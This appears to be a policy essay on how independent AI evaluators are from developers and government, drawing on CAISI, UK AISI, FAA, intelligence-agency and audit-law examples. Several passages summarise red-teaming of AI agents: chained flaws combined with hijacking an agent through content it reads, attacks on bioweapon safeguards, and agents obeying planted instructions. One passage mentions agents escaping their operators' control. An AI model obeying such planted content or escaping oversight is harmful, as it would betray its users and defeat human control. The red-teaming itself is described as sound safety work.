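The best argument for close cooperation is CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent in the summer of 2025. CAISI had early access to the OpenAI product, which can operate a computer and visit websites for its user, and learned how OpenAI had built it. After the release, CAISI's team found two previously unknown security flaws.

At first, the team thought the product's other protections made both flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking an AI agent through the material the agent reads, and the combined attack worked in about half of the team's attempts. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonated the user on websites the user had logged in to. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to its *Working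 with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

From May to August 2025, UK AISI attacked the safeguards meant to stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to make biological weapons. OpenAI provided prototypes of the safeguards, models with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of its internal safety monitors. It also turned off individual defences so that UK AISI could test the others separately. They met about once a week. When UK AISI found a way through, OpenAI would strengthen the safeguards and UK AISI would attack again. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

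Some of these flaws would have been much harder to find if the testers had been kept at a distance for the sake of independence and had worked only from the public product. CAISI's attack also required expertise in both traditional computer security and AI. Users were safer within a day of CAISI's report.

UK AISI spent months helping to improve OpenAI's safeguards and then judged the result, which is a problem because it was partly reviewing its own work. It concluded that the work had substantially strengthened the safeguards, and OpenAI used that opinion in its own account of the project. The opinion may be right, since towards the end universal attacks required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings while the testers were developing them.

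The risk of bias depends on what the tester did. A team that reports a vulnerability and leaves the repair to the company has little of its own work to defend. If it recommends a particular repair, it has a greater stake in whether that repair works. Either team may also keep checking the kinds of attack it knows best and miss others. A jailbreak test limits bias somewhat because an attack either succeeds or fails, but a general verdict such as "substantially strengthened" depends more on the tester's judgment.

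A second team could measure what the first one missed. Suppose that both teams test the same unrepaired version of a product. The first finds 12 flaws, and the second finds 10, of which 6 were also on the first team's list. The second team has rediscovered 6 of the first team's 12 flaws, so it seems to find about half of what is there. The estimated total is

total flaws = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

Together the teams have found 16 flaws, so about 4 remain. Ecologists use the same method to count fish by catching, marking and releasing them. The method assumes that the teams work separately and that all flaws are equally easy to find. In practice, both teams are likely to miss the harder ones, so 4 is probably too low. The estimate is still useful because it doesn't rely on the first team's opinion of its own work.

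As with embedded teams, an institute could also assign the verdict to staff who had no part in the work. UK AISI is large enough to do this for at least some subjects, but CAISI might not be.

### The director who lasted four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI. He was out of the job four days later.

Accounts of what happened differ. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a Commerce Department official said the department had decided to move in another direction while Burns was still going through the hiring formalities. According to the Wall Street Journal article, he had been leading CAISI for some days when the White House abruptly asked him to resign. The department replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science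 in Trump's first term.

Officials may have been right to worry about Burns's ties to the industry. CAISI tests Anthropic's models, and Burns had just come from Anthropic. Tom's Hardware reports that he gave up Anthropic equity to take the post, which dealt with the most obvious financial conflict. But he may still have had friends there and felt loyal to old colleagues, and he might have wanted to return one day. A director can also influence every evaluation through hiring, budgets and the choice of what to test.

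The other possible explanation for Burns's removal is political interference. The administration was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Some officials told the Wall Street Journal they thought Burns was removed because of this dispute. Representative Ro Khanna (2026) wrote in an August letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that many people believed the same.

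The reported facts fit the political reading somewhat better. Burns's career was publicly known when the department chose him. He had also worked for OpenAI, another company that CAISI tests, but the reported objections concern only Anthropic. Burns could also have used the ordinary remedy of recusal and left Anthropic's evaluations to a deputy. For a year after leaving a company, federal officials should normally stay out of specific matters in which that company is a party if a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality. An administration worried about industry ties in general would probably have announced a rule for every future director, and none of these reports mentions one.

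However, the evidence about motives comes mostly from anonymous officials. The Commerce Department may have chosen Burns without consulting people in the White House who had a sincere objection. Both readings could also be partly true, because an official might care about a real conflict of interest only when it involves a company the administration dislikes.

A government in a dispute with a developer has a stake in how that developer's models are evaluated. In June 2026 the administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw a new model three days after its general release, according to The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*. Officials cited a security vulnerability and earlier lapses. If CAISI had published a harsh report on the model that week, readers could reasonably have wondered whether CAISI's scientists or their superiors had decided the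 conclusion. A flattering report on a company the administration favours would raise the same doubt.

CAISI's leadership has remained unstable. Fall resigned in July, and NIST director Arvind Raman took on the additional role of acting head, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). By October the administration had renamed the unit the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Supporters told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the unit more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics feared that officials might alter or mute its findings to suit the industry.

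Stricter rules on industry ties would not address that fear, because a future director with no connection to any AI company would still know how quickly Burns lost the job. A fixed term and a duty to give public reasons for any early dismissal would offer some protection. Congress would probably have to provide these protections, and in May 2026 CAISI still had no permanent basis in law.

### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

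The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has relied on industry expertise for much longer and to a much greater degree. It lets approved employees of aircraft manufacturers do part of its certification work, checking whether designs meet the rules while they remain on the manufacturer's payroll. Boeing had about 1,500 such employees, and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff.

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor triggered MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. After test flights in 2016, Boeing had increased the maximum amount MCAS could move the aircraft's horizontal tail per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

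The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2021 that some FAA flight-test staff had known about the change to MCAS, while key certification engineers had not. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. By late 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. The inspector general also found that the delegation programme's structure did not give the Boeing employees in it enough independence.

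A House committee that investigated the same events published its findings in September 2020. One Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also described cases, not all of them about the MAX, in which FAA managers who received no salary from Boeing sided with the company against the agency's own technical experts.

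Delegation therefore contributed to the failure, but so did Boeing's poor design decisions and its withholding of information. In January 2020, an expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded that delegation was a sound and necessary part of certification, and recommended improving it. This is some evidence against blaming the use of industry staff in itself, though the committee was reviewing the certification process, not investigating the crashes.

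Congress kept delegation but tightened it in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it at large manufacturers and provide them with advisers from its own staff. Supervisors may not interfere with these employees' work, and employers may not stop them from talking to the FAA. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, and the FAA must review certain critical design features itself before it can delegate them. But in 2024 an expert panel required by Congress found that Boeing managers still had opportunities to retaliate against these employees, particularly through pay and layoff rankings.

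Unlike Boeing's representatives, CAISI's former industry staff have left the companies and draw government salaries. The closer parallel in AI is a developer that tests its own model and gives the government a summary. Aviation also has detailed rules for checking a design, developed over decades of accident investigations, while AI evaluators still disagree about what a good test is. Most importantly, the FAA can keep an airliner from being sold in the United States by refusing to certify it, while CAISI's agreements with developers let them release a model regardless of its findings.

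Most of these differences put AI evaluators in a weaker position than the FAA, but one problem is almost the same for both. Boeing changed MCAS after the FAA's engineers had formed their view of it, and a developer can change a model or its safeguards after the government's last test. An evaluator can guard against this by identifying the exact version it tested and asking to be told about every later change that might affect the result.

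### Does government need the industry's people?

The argument for relying on industry expertise starts from the claim that few people can test a frontier model well. As with private evaluators, this is truer of some tasks than others. OpenAI itself praised the two institutes for bringing knowledge of national security and measurement to their joint work.

The claim that people with the necessary skills mostly come from the companies is stronger for training models than for testing them. Only the developers train the largest models, so they have trained most of the people who know how to do it. Testing methods are easier to learn elsewhere. Sayash Kapoor, an academic who studies the evaluation of agents, told the Associated Press that earlier tests would check only whether an agent had booked the right flight, and could miss a serious mistake along the way. People can notice this kind of flaw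 without having worked for a developer.

Some also argue that government cannot find or train people from outside industry quickly enough. This is partly a matter of budgets. If CAISI paid 20 specialists $400,000 each, which is probably less than some could earn in industry, it would spend $8 million of its $10 million before buying any computing power. Ordinary federal salaries also stop a little below $200,000, so Congress would need to allow an exception as well as provide the money. Higher pay would help recruit people from universities and make it easier for staff to resist job offers from the companies they test, but it would not end a former OpenAI researcher's friendships at the company.

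Even if all three claims are true, former employees do not necessarily have to judge their old companies. Suppose an institute has 30 technical staff, including four from each of five developers. If the four from OpenAI withdraw from every review of OpenAI, 26 people remain, so recusal causes little disruption. It is much more disruptive when the institute has three biologists and two of them came from the same company, or when the person who must withdraw is the director.

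The argument also depends on government being able to use industry experts without adopting the industry's outlook. Officials who learned from developers what counts as a normal test, a tolerable risk or a reasonable deadline may reach the developers' conclusions in good faith. This is capture through expertise, which declarations of shareholdings will not reveal. It can also affect officials who never worked in the industry, as the FAA managers who sided with Boeing illustrate. However, former employees are sometimes the people who best know a company's weaknesses and are most skeptical of its assurances.

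Secondments, in which experts join an institute for a year or two and then return to their employer, bring in fresh knowledge. An expert seconded from a company has a stronger tie to it than a former employee does, because she expects to go back. Keeping her off reviews of her own employer would still leave her judging its competitors. It would be safer to have her build tools and explain training methods while permanent staff judge the models. Secondments from universities avoid most of this problem, and US law already allows federal agencies to bring in academics this way.

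University panels could check an institute's methods and recheck some of its results. Tenured academics are hard to punish, and a panel can include statisticians, biologists and psychologists whom a small institute could not employ full-time. But panels meet occasionally, while a developer may allow only a week or two for testing before a release. Some academics also take industry grants, and panel members would need security clearance for the most sensitive work. Panels are better suited to reviewing how an institute works or a finished evaluation than to testing models against a deadline.

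Legal power to compel access would reduce an institute's need to please the companies. UK AISI could have insisted on testing GPT-5.5's final safeguards, and CAISI could have asked for internal records without worrying about its next invitation. But legal power would not secure goodwill, and the weekly meetings and custom-built versions that OpenAI gave UK AISI would be hard to require by law. A law could set a minimum level of access and leave companies free to offer more. Government would still need people who could tell when what they received was incomplete. The FAA had the legal power to refuse the 737 MAX, but approved it while key engineers were relying on an outdated description of MCAS.

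## Government evaluators that work with intelligence agencies

Governments have brought intelligence and security agencies into AI testing because these agencies know more than most people trained at AI companies about how to assemble a nuclear weapon or which power grids a hostile government is trying to break into. The agencies take no fees from developers, so companies have little influence over their judgement. But the agencies have their own uses for powerful AI, and they do most of their work in secret.

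### What the agencies contribute

To find out whether a model could help someone build a nuclear device, an evaluator has to know which steps are hard and which facts a builder would lack. Much of that information is classified under US law, so only people with security clearances can write the questions and mark the answers. Testing whether a model can plan cyberattacks also takes specialist knowledge, because a plan that impresses an academic may look useless to someone who breaks into foreign networks professionally. Many such people work at the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence abroad and helps defend US government systems.

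Classified tests also need secure computers. The questions can reveal what the government knows, so evaluators cannot type them into a chatbot on a company's servers. They can instead install a copy of the model on a closed government network and keep the questions and answers there. But unless some of the company's engineers also have clearances, they may learn only that the model did something dangerous in a certain field, which makes the fault hard to fix.

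Agencies can sometimes turn secret knowledge into something a company can use. Anthropic built a filter for nuclear questions with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for US nuclear weapons. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that the filter had distinguished dangerous conversations from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in early tests.

In November 2024, the US government set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce to pool this expertise. Its first members came from the Defense Department, including the NSA, the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. They agreed to share staff and equipment, develop tests together, and jointly assess risks from nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and military uses of AI. Little about the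 taskforce's findings is public, but it was chaired by a civilian office, the US AI Safety Institute (later CAISI), which at the time could still publish its own reports.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump gave the security agencies a much larger role on 2 June 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for developers to submit models for review.

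| Question | What the order says | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which models are covered? | The NSA's director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant, the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other defence officials | The threshold, which is part of the classified process |
| Who tests them? | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the design of the process; developers give access to "the Federal Government" | Which agency does the testing |
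| For how long? | Up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners" | Any minimum |
| Who learns the results? | Developers and researchers, "as appropriate" | Whether the public learns anything |
| What follows a bad result? | The section authorises no compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits | Whether officials may use other powers |

The order does not mention CAISI. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, advises on the design of the process but is not among those the NSA's director must consult about a particular model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes.

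The order gives the government at most 30 days with a model, so a company that offered three days would still comply. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware. The EU's code of practice instead sets a minimum of 20 working days, which is about as long as 30 calendar days. The American window comes before release to trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and not immediately before public release, as press reports often say. A developer could therefore change the model several times between the government's test and the public launch.

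Under the order, a company could learn on the last day of the review that its model can disable a power grid and still release it the next morning. But the government has other ways to stop the company, as it showed the same month when it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw a model. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asked whether officials might use the review to impose "soft mandates" or win concessions. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that technology companies were pitching ideas in August to keep federal contracts flowing. A developer that hopes to sell to the Pentagon may not feel free to refuse a voluntary review by one of the Pentagon's agencies.

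The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned members of Congress that the scheme would have gaps if major developers stayed out, if officials drew the criteria narrowly, or if reviews were too short. It added that keeping sensitive details about models in federal computer systems could attract hackers.

### The unpublished framework

The order directed officials to design the framework "with AI developers". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on the draft, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian article that relays reporting by Axios. In early August a White House official confirmed that the framework was complete and that the White House would discuss it with industry that Tuesday, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials planned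 to share the criteria only with developers and researchers who needed them. One official said that the White House would not necessarily publish something just because it was unclassified.

Advice from companies can improve such a document, as it can with private evaluations. But the companies that gave this advice were the ones under review, and outsiders cannot see which of their suggestions officials accepted.

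The framework was still unpublished on 10 September. That day, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the administration nor the companies were required to release the results of a review, or even say whether they had taken part. Sam Altman had said the previous week that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". The public might not have known about that review if he hadn't mentioned it.

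The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act. Its *Complaint* (2026) then asked a court to make four federal bodies disclose it quickly. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of 30 October, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One was a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July.

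For that document, the government cited exemptions 1, 3 and 5 of the Act, which cover classified information, information that other laws protect, and the government's internal deliberations. Exemption 5 would be a weak reason if officials had given the same text to companies, because the text would no longer be purely internal. The index does not show whether they had.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

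Before the order, CAISI published some of its assessments, including a September 2025 comparison of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted by an attacker. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the report to warn against relying on foreign AI. The finding may well be right, and CAISI explained its methods, but the US government had an obvious reason to publish it because it wants American models to win abroad.

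In June 2026, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while they carried out the new order, according to the Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times. The order does not contain this instruction. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI plans and working closely together.

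Some officials were upset with Cairncross because they thought he was taking control of model evaluation. They also thought the order had assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI pressed the administration to preserve CAISI's power. White House adviser David Sacks worried that an overzealous testing process would slow the industry, whichever agency ran it.

Pausing publication is reasonable while agencies work out who may release what, but this excuse weakens as the months pass. Officials finished the framework in August, and that month members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. In November the office was still not publishing its research, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

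The office has still made some work public. On 16 October, under its new name, CAISSI, it joined the NSA and CISA in issuing ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents escape their operators' control during training or testing. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the practices include using independent external auditors and assuming that agents will often find and exploit security gaps. Later that month Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that it developed with CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models and found that they mostly answered even when they recognised that a question could have harmful uses.

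CAISSI therefore still gives general advice and helps build tests, but it no longer publishes its own verdicts on models. Readers of the DualChem results should know that they came from Scale, and that Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of Scale in June 2025.

### Jay Clayton's role

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new group called the Super Intelligence Force. The director heads the US intelligence community and is the president's main intelligence adviser. Clayton became director in August and had previously been a corporate lawyer, a federal prosecutor and the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*

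The administration's AI task force coordinates federal policy on AI. Its other members run the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Pentagon's research and engineering, and the federal personnel office. According to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*, they answer directly to Trump and his chief of staff, and had 120 days, or until about 1 February 2027, to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that task force officials met in early December with the companies that had signed the White House accord.

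Clayton does not test models, and nothing public suggests he has influenced a test result. But his report may affect which agencies do the testing and how much they publish. The force's task is to keep America ahead, and Clayton said in an interview quoted in The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* that "the risk of not being first is high". Someone who believes that may treat an alarming result as a reason to go faster. His time at the SEC counts in his favour, since the commission's job is to make companies tell investors the truth. The FTC's seat also gives consumer protection some representation in the group.

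### The British arrangement

UK AISI has had links with the security services from the start. In 2023 the director of GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, joined the advisory board of the taskforce that became the institute. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office. The government also wanted it to work more closely with the defence ministry's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ.

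Yet the institute kept publishing. Its testing software, Inspect, is free for anyone to use. The institute published a criticism of research on scheming five months after changing its name, and in December 2025 it released a Frontier AI Trends Report with combined results from two years of testing. The report covered models' cyber and biological skills as well as people's emotional reliance on AI, so some work outside security continued under the new name.

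UK AISI withholds some information. It sent OpenAI its detailed vulnerability reports in private, and combined results are of limited use for comparing developers. The institute must answer freedom of information requests because it is part of an ordinary ministry, but anything GCHQ supplied is exempt, however strong the public interest in releasing it.

The British example shows that an evaluator can use an intelligence agency's expertise and still inform the public. Which body is in charge seems to matter most. UK AISI belongs to the science ministry and takes advice from the security services, while the American order leaves the decision on covered models to the NSA. But ministers chose UK AISI's new name and announced what it would no longer focus on, and their successors could narrow its work again.

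### Independent of companies, but not of government

Security agencies may want to use the capabilities they test. The Congressional Research Service reports that days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum telling national security agencies to cooperate with developers so that the agencies' staff could widely use the best models. The NSA is therefore evaluating the hacking skills of models it may want to use for its own hacking.

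Working with an intelligence agency probably does little to distort an evaluator's measurements, because an agency that plans to use a model needs to know what it can do. The agency's interests are more likely to affect what it does with the results, including whom it tells. It might keep quiet about a weakness in a model that foreign officials use, or be lenient with a developer whose product it wants. It might also ask for a longer delay before release so that it can use a new ability before its targets learn to defend against it.

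The NSA has faced the same choice over ordinary software. For years it kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret and used it for spying. In April 2017 hackers published the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw, and a month later other hackers used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organisations had not installed it.

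In its defence, the NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 90% of the flaws that went through its internal review. Under a policy the government published in 2017, several agencies decide together whether to disclose a flaw. This is a good partial answer, because the agency that wants to exploit a flaw no longer decides alone. Executive Order 14409 sets up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute repairs, but it does not specify whether the 2017 policy covers weaknesses in AI models themselves.

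Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to notice when an agency puts its own interests first. In 2006 NIST issued an encryption standard that included a random-number generator promoted by the NSA. The next year two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever had chosen the generator's constants could hold a secret key for predicting its output. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014, after leaked documents suggested that the NSA had planted the weakness. A panel of outside experts advised NIST to build enough expertise of its own to reject the NSA's advice when necessary. The Microsoft researchers were able to find the problem because the standard was public, and they could not have done the same with a classified benchmark.

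Some secrecy is good practice for any evaluator. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that models learn tests that circulate widely, which makes their scores unreliable. A detailed test of hacking skill could also teach people to hack. These are reasons to hide test questions and attack details, but not the names of participating companies, the agency that did the testing or the rules for choosing trusted partners. It is especially hard to see why the public may not know the criteria that make a model covered, since officials are willing to explain them to developers, who have the strongest motive to stay just below the threshold.

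Early access to a frontier model is valuable, so choosing partners in secret invites favouritism. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* argues that the administration has played AI companies off against one another and retaliated against those that set limits on the use of their technology. The group is suing the government. No public evidence shows that officials have misused the framework, but such evidence would be hard to find while every record stays secret. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Publishing them would not reveal how to attack a computer.

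Security tests also leave out other harms. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The order supports his complaint, since it would not cover a model that could help design a biological virus but was mediocre at hacking. A test of hacking skill also cannot show whether a model rejects loan applicants because of their race.

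It is reasonable for evaluators to specialise, and nobody expects METR to test for racial discrimination either. But if a company advertises that the government has reviewed its model, customers may think the model is safe in general. Legislators might also stop funding other tests because they think the security agencies have already done enough testing.

### Checks on a secret evaluator

Legislators can question officials and cut agencies' budgets, and members of the intelligence committees can read classified material, though they often cannot disclose it. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that the government was relying on a secret interpretation of surveillance law. The public learned only through a leak in 2013 that the NSA had been using that interpretation to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress can restrain an agency, but it is less able to tell the public whether to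 trust a particular verdict.

Outside experts with security clearances could recheck the tests. The Federation of American Scientists wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers' money. Appointing them would add expertise and reduce company influence, but it would reduce government influence less, because the centres are sponsored by the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. Federal agencies would also keep the final decision.

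A reviewer with its own legal mandate could more easily contradict an agency. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal body whose members have security clearances, reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone-records programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Officials had defended the programme as vital. But in January 2025 Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum.

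Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal departments, can also read secret records and publish their findings with the sensitive parts removed. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general published a report on the FBI's investigation of the Trump campaign, which identified 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications to wiretap a former campaign adviser. An inspector general could similarly check whether the NSA had applied its threshold equally to every company, but judging whether the threshold made sense would require AI specialists. Inspectors general can also lose their jobs. Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025, and a judge later ruled that he had done so unlawfully but did not reinstate them.

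Unclassified summaries are the easiest remedy, though they can be too vague to help. On 2 December 2026 the NSA said that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. A joint statement with other officials added that the threat was not immediate and widespread, but readers had no way to check either claim.

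A better summary would name the models and the agency that tested them. It would also say how many days the agency had, what kinds of danger it looked for, and whether it tested again after the developer's fixes. These details would help an attacker very little. A reviewer with a security clearance from outside the Defense Department could then compare the summary with the secret findings and say publicly whether it was fair.

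## Independence rules in law and voluntary accords

Most of the evaluators described so far work on terms that a company or government agency set case by case. Since 2025 the European Union and three American states have begun to write general rules, and six AI companies have promised outside audits in an accord with the White House. Supporters of such rules usually take financial auditing as their model, which Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* calls "perhaps the closest analogy".

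### What Enron changed

In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and about $27 million for other work, much of it consulting. It had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing, so it was partly checking its own work. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. One of Andersen's in-house specialists had objected to Enron's accounting. Soon after the partners' decision, following complaints from Enron, Andersen stopped the specialist from advising on the audit.

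Enron went bankrupt that December after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. In June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by shredding Enron documents, and the firm gave up auditing listed companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. WorldCom, another Andersen client, had admitted an even larger fraud by July 2002, when Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

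Under the act, an accounting firm may not sell certain services to a listed company that it audits, including bookkeeping, internal auditing and the design of financial information systems. Other services, such as tax advice, need approval from the company's audit committee, a group of directors who may not take consulting fees from the company. This committee, rather than the executives whose figures are being checked, hires, pays and oversees the auditor. The partners who lead and review an audit must hand over to colleagues after five years, but the company can keep the same firm.

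Congress also created a public overseer, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Firms that audit listed companies must register with it, and its inspectors review a selection of finished audits. It can fine a firm or bar it from auditing. Listed companies fund the board through compulsory fees, so a company cannot withhold money from it after a bad experience.

Clients still pay their auditors, and inspectors still find a lot of poor work. In about 46% of the audits inspectors reviewed in 2023, the auditor had signed off without enough evidence for some part of its opinion. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the share among all audits is probably lower. It is also hard to know how much of the poor work comes from auditors wanting to please clients rather than from the difficulty of auditing.

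A listed company must have an auditor but can replace it. If it does, it must announce the change and disclose any recent disagreements with the old auditor, who must state publicly whether it agrees with the company's account. This rule is older than Sarbanes-Oxley and gets less attention, but it would suit AI well because developers can now drop an evaluator without telling anyone. None of the American rules below includes it.

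### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce any systemic risks, meaning risks of very large-scale harm. It recommends outside evaluators but does not require them, NPR reports. But companies that sign the safety chapter of the code of practice, published in July 2025, agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test their models in addition to their own staff. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed that chapter, and Meta has refused.

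The code lets a developer skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer searched early for an evaluator and found nobody qualified, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

The duties in the act have applied to new models since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break them, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The code is voluntary, and a company that doesn't follow it can try to show that it complies with the act by other means.

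The European Commission's AI Office is working out which evaluators count as qualified and independent. According to *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the office presented a scoring system to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026 and, on 21 October, published a report on the discussion. The office says evaluators should be free from the developer's "managerial, financial or operational influence". It describes these as its current views, which may change, so they are guidance rather than law.

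A score can reflect degrees of independence, but it needs a separate minimum for independence. Otherwise, an evaluator with 9 out of 10 for skill and 2 for independence would get the same average as one with 5 and 6, and a developer could always choose the more skilled but less independent evaluator.

The act also lets the AI Office appoint experts to evaluate a model, and demand access for them, if the developer's information is insufficient or the office needs to investigate a systemic risk. These experts must be independent of every AI developer, not only the one under review. No American agency has this power under the rules discussed here. Of these instruments, the act comes closest to taking the choice of evaluator away from the developer.

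Guaranteed time would also help. According to NPR, SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before public release, but it got four. The code's standard is 20. SecureBio was only one of several testers, so its experience does not prove that OpenAI broke the code, but it shows how far ordinary practice is from the written standard.

### Illinois and New York

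Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later, and the first public reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, developers must hire a third-party auditor every year if they have yearly revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and checks whether it has complied with the act's main section, including the requirement to follow its own published safety framework. The act does not require the auditor to decide whether a model is safe, so a developer could pass by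 following an undemanding framework.

Under the act, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the results. The report must also name everyone who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest, though these conflicts do not disqualify them.

The Illinois act does not define "financial interest". If the phrase covers only investments, a firm in Arthur Andersen's position would qualify as an auditor. Andersen's fees did not depend on a favourable verdict, and its conflict of interest came from consulting income, not from shares in Enron. If the phrase also covers a large commercial relationship, Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic could rule Accenture out as Anthropic's auditor in Illinois. The state's attorney general or a court will probably have to decide.

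The rules on access are stronger. The auditor must get all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes. The developer can require the auditor to read them on site and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a copy. It may make redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe each one and give the reason for it as far as those concerns allow. State officials are also entitled only to the redacted version, so they may be unable to check whether a redaction was justified.

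Two gaps could weaken the audits. The 30 days begin when the developer receives the report, and the act does not stop a developer from dismissing an auditor that is about to deliver an unfavorable one. The whistleblower protections cover reports to state and federal officials and to certain people inside the company, but not to the auditor. An employee whose job is to talk to outside investigators, as Tomek Korbak's was, would gain little from them.

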